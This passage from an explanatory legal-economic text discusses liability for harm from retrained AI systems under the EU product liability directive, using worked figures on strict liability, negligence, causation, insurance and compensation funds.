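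The patient's strongest claim is against the vendor, because the patient does not have to prove that the vendor was careless. The hospital's negligence does not reduce what the vendor owes the patient, and no contract can take away the patient's claim. After paying, the vendor can try to recover part of the money from the other liable parties.

The data company's liability is the least certain. The preamble excludes mere information from the definition of a product, but it counts a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a related service, which can be a component. A service qualifies only if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Without new records, the alarm would still sound but could no longer retrain, so whether the data supply qualifies depends on whether a court regards retraining as a function. Either way, the data company could escape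 liability under the directive if the vendor had asked for records without treatment times.

### Strict liability, negligence and insurance

Suppose drift in the vendor's alarms causes €2 million of harm a year, and a holdout group costing €500,000 would prevent €1.5 million of it. A court that knew these figures would find the vendor negligent for not having one. The vendor would therefore pay for the holdout group under either negligence or strict liability. The remaining €500,000 of harm would fall on patients under negligence and on the vendor under strict liability. Strict liability also gives the vendor a reason to consider retraining less often, a choice that courts are badly placed to judge. The case for negligence is that strict liability might make a useful alarm too expensive to offer, although the vendor could pass much of the cost on to hospitals.

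Under both strict liability and negligence, victims must prove causation. If only one in five can, the vendor would face at most €400,000 a year in claims without the holdout group. That is less than the group costs, so the vendor would save money under either rule by not having one. For slow and diffuse harms, the rules on evidence can therefore matter more than the choice between strict liability and negligence.

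Liability insurance spreads the cost, but it pays only what the insured company owes, so it doesn't help a victim who can't prove a case. Insurers could reward prevention by charging less to companies that keep logs and holdout groups. But insurers prefer to cover losses that happen independently, like house fires, and one bad update can affect every customer of a vendor on the same day. The German trade article *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns that the new law may leave gaps in businesses' existing cover.

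A compensation fund could pay people without asking each of them to prove causation. Article 8 of the directive allows member states to use such schemes when victims can't recover from anyone liable, preferably without public money, but only for the kinds of damage the directive covers. A national scheme for borrowers would need its own law. It could charge the lender 2/13 of the total losses of the 52,000 customers who defaulted. If everyone lost the same amount, this would equal the losses of the 8,000 whose defaults were caused by retraining, so the lender would pay for as much harm as it caused. But the other 44,000 would also receive money, and the 8,000 would get back only 15 percent of what they lost. Calculating the charge would also require an audit, and a flat fee that didn't depend on the audit's findings would give the lender little financial reason to retrain more carefully.
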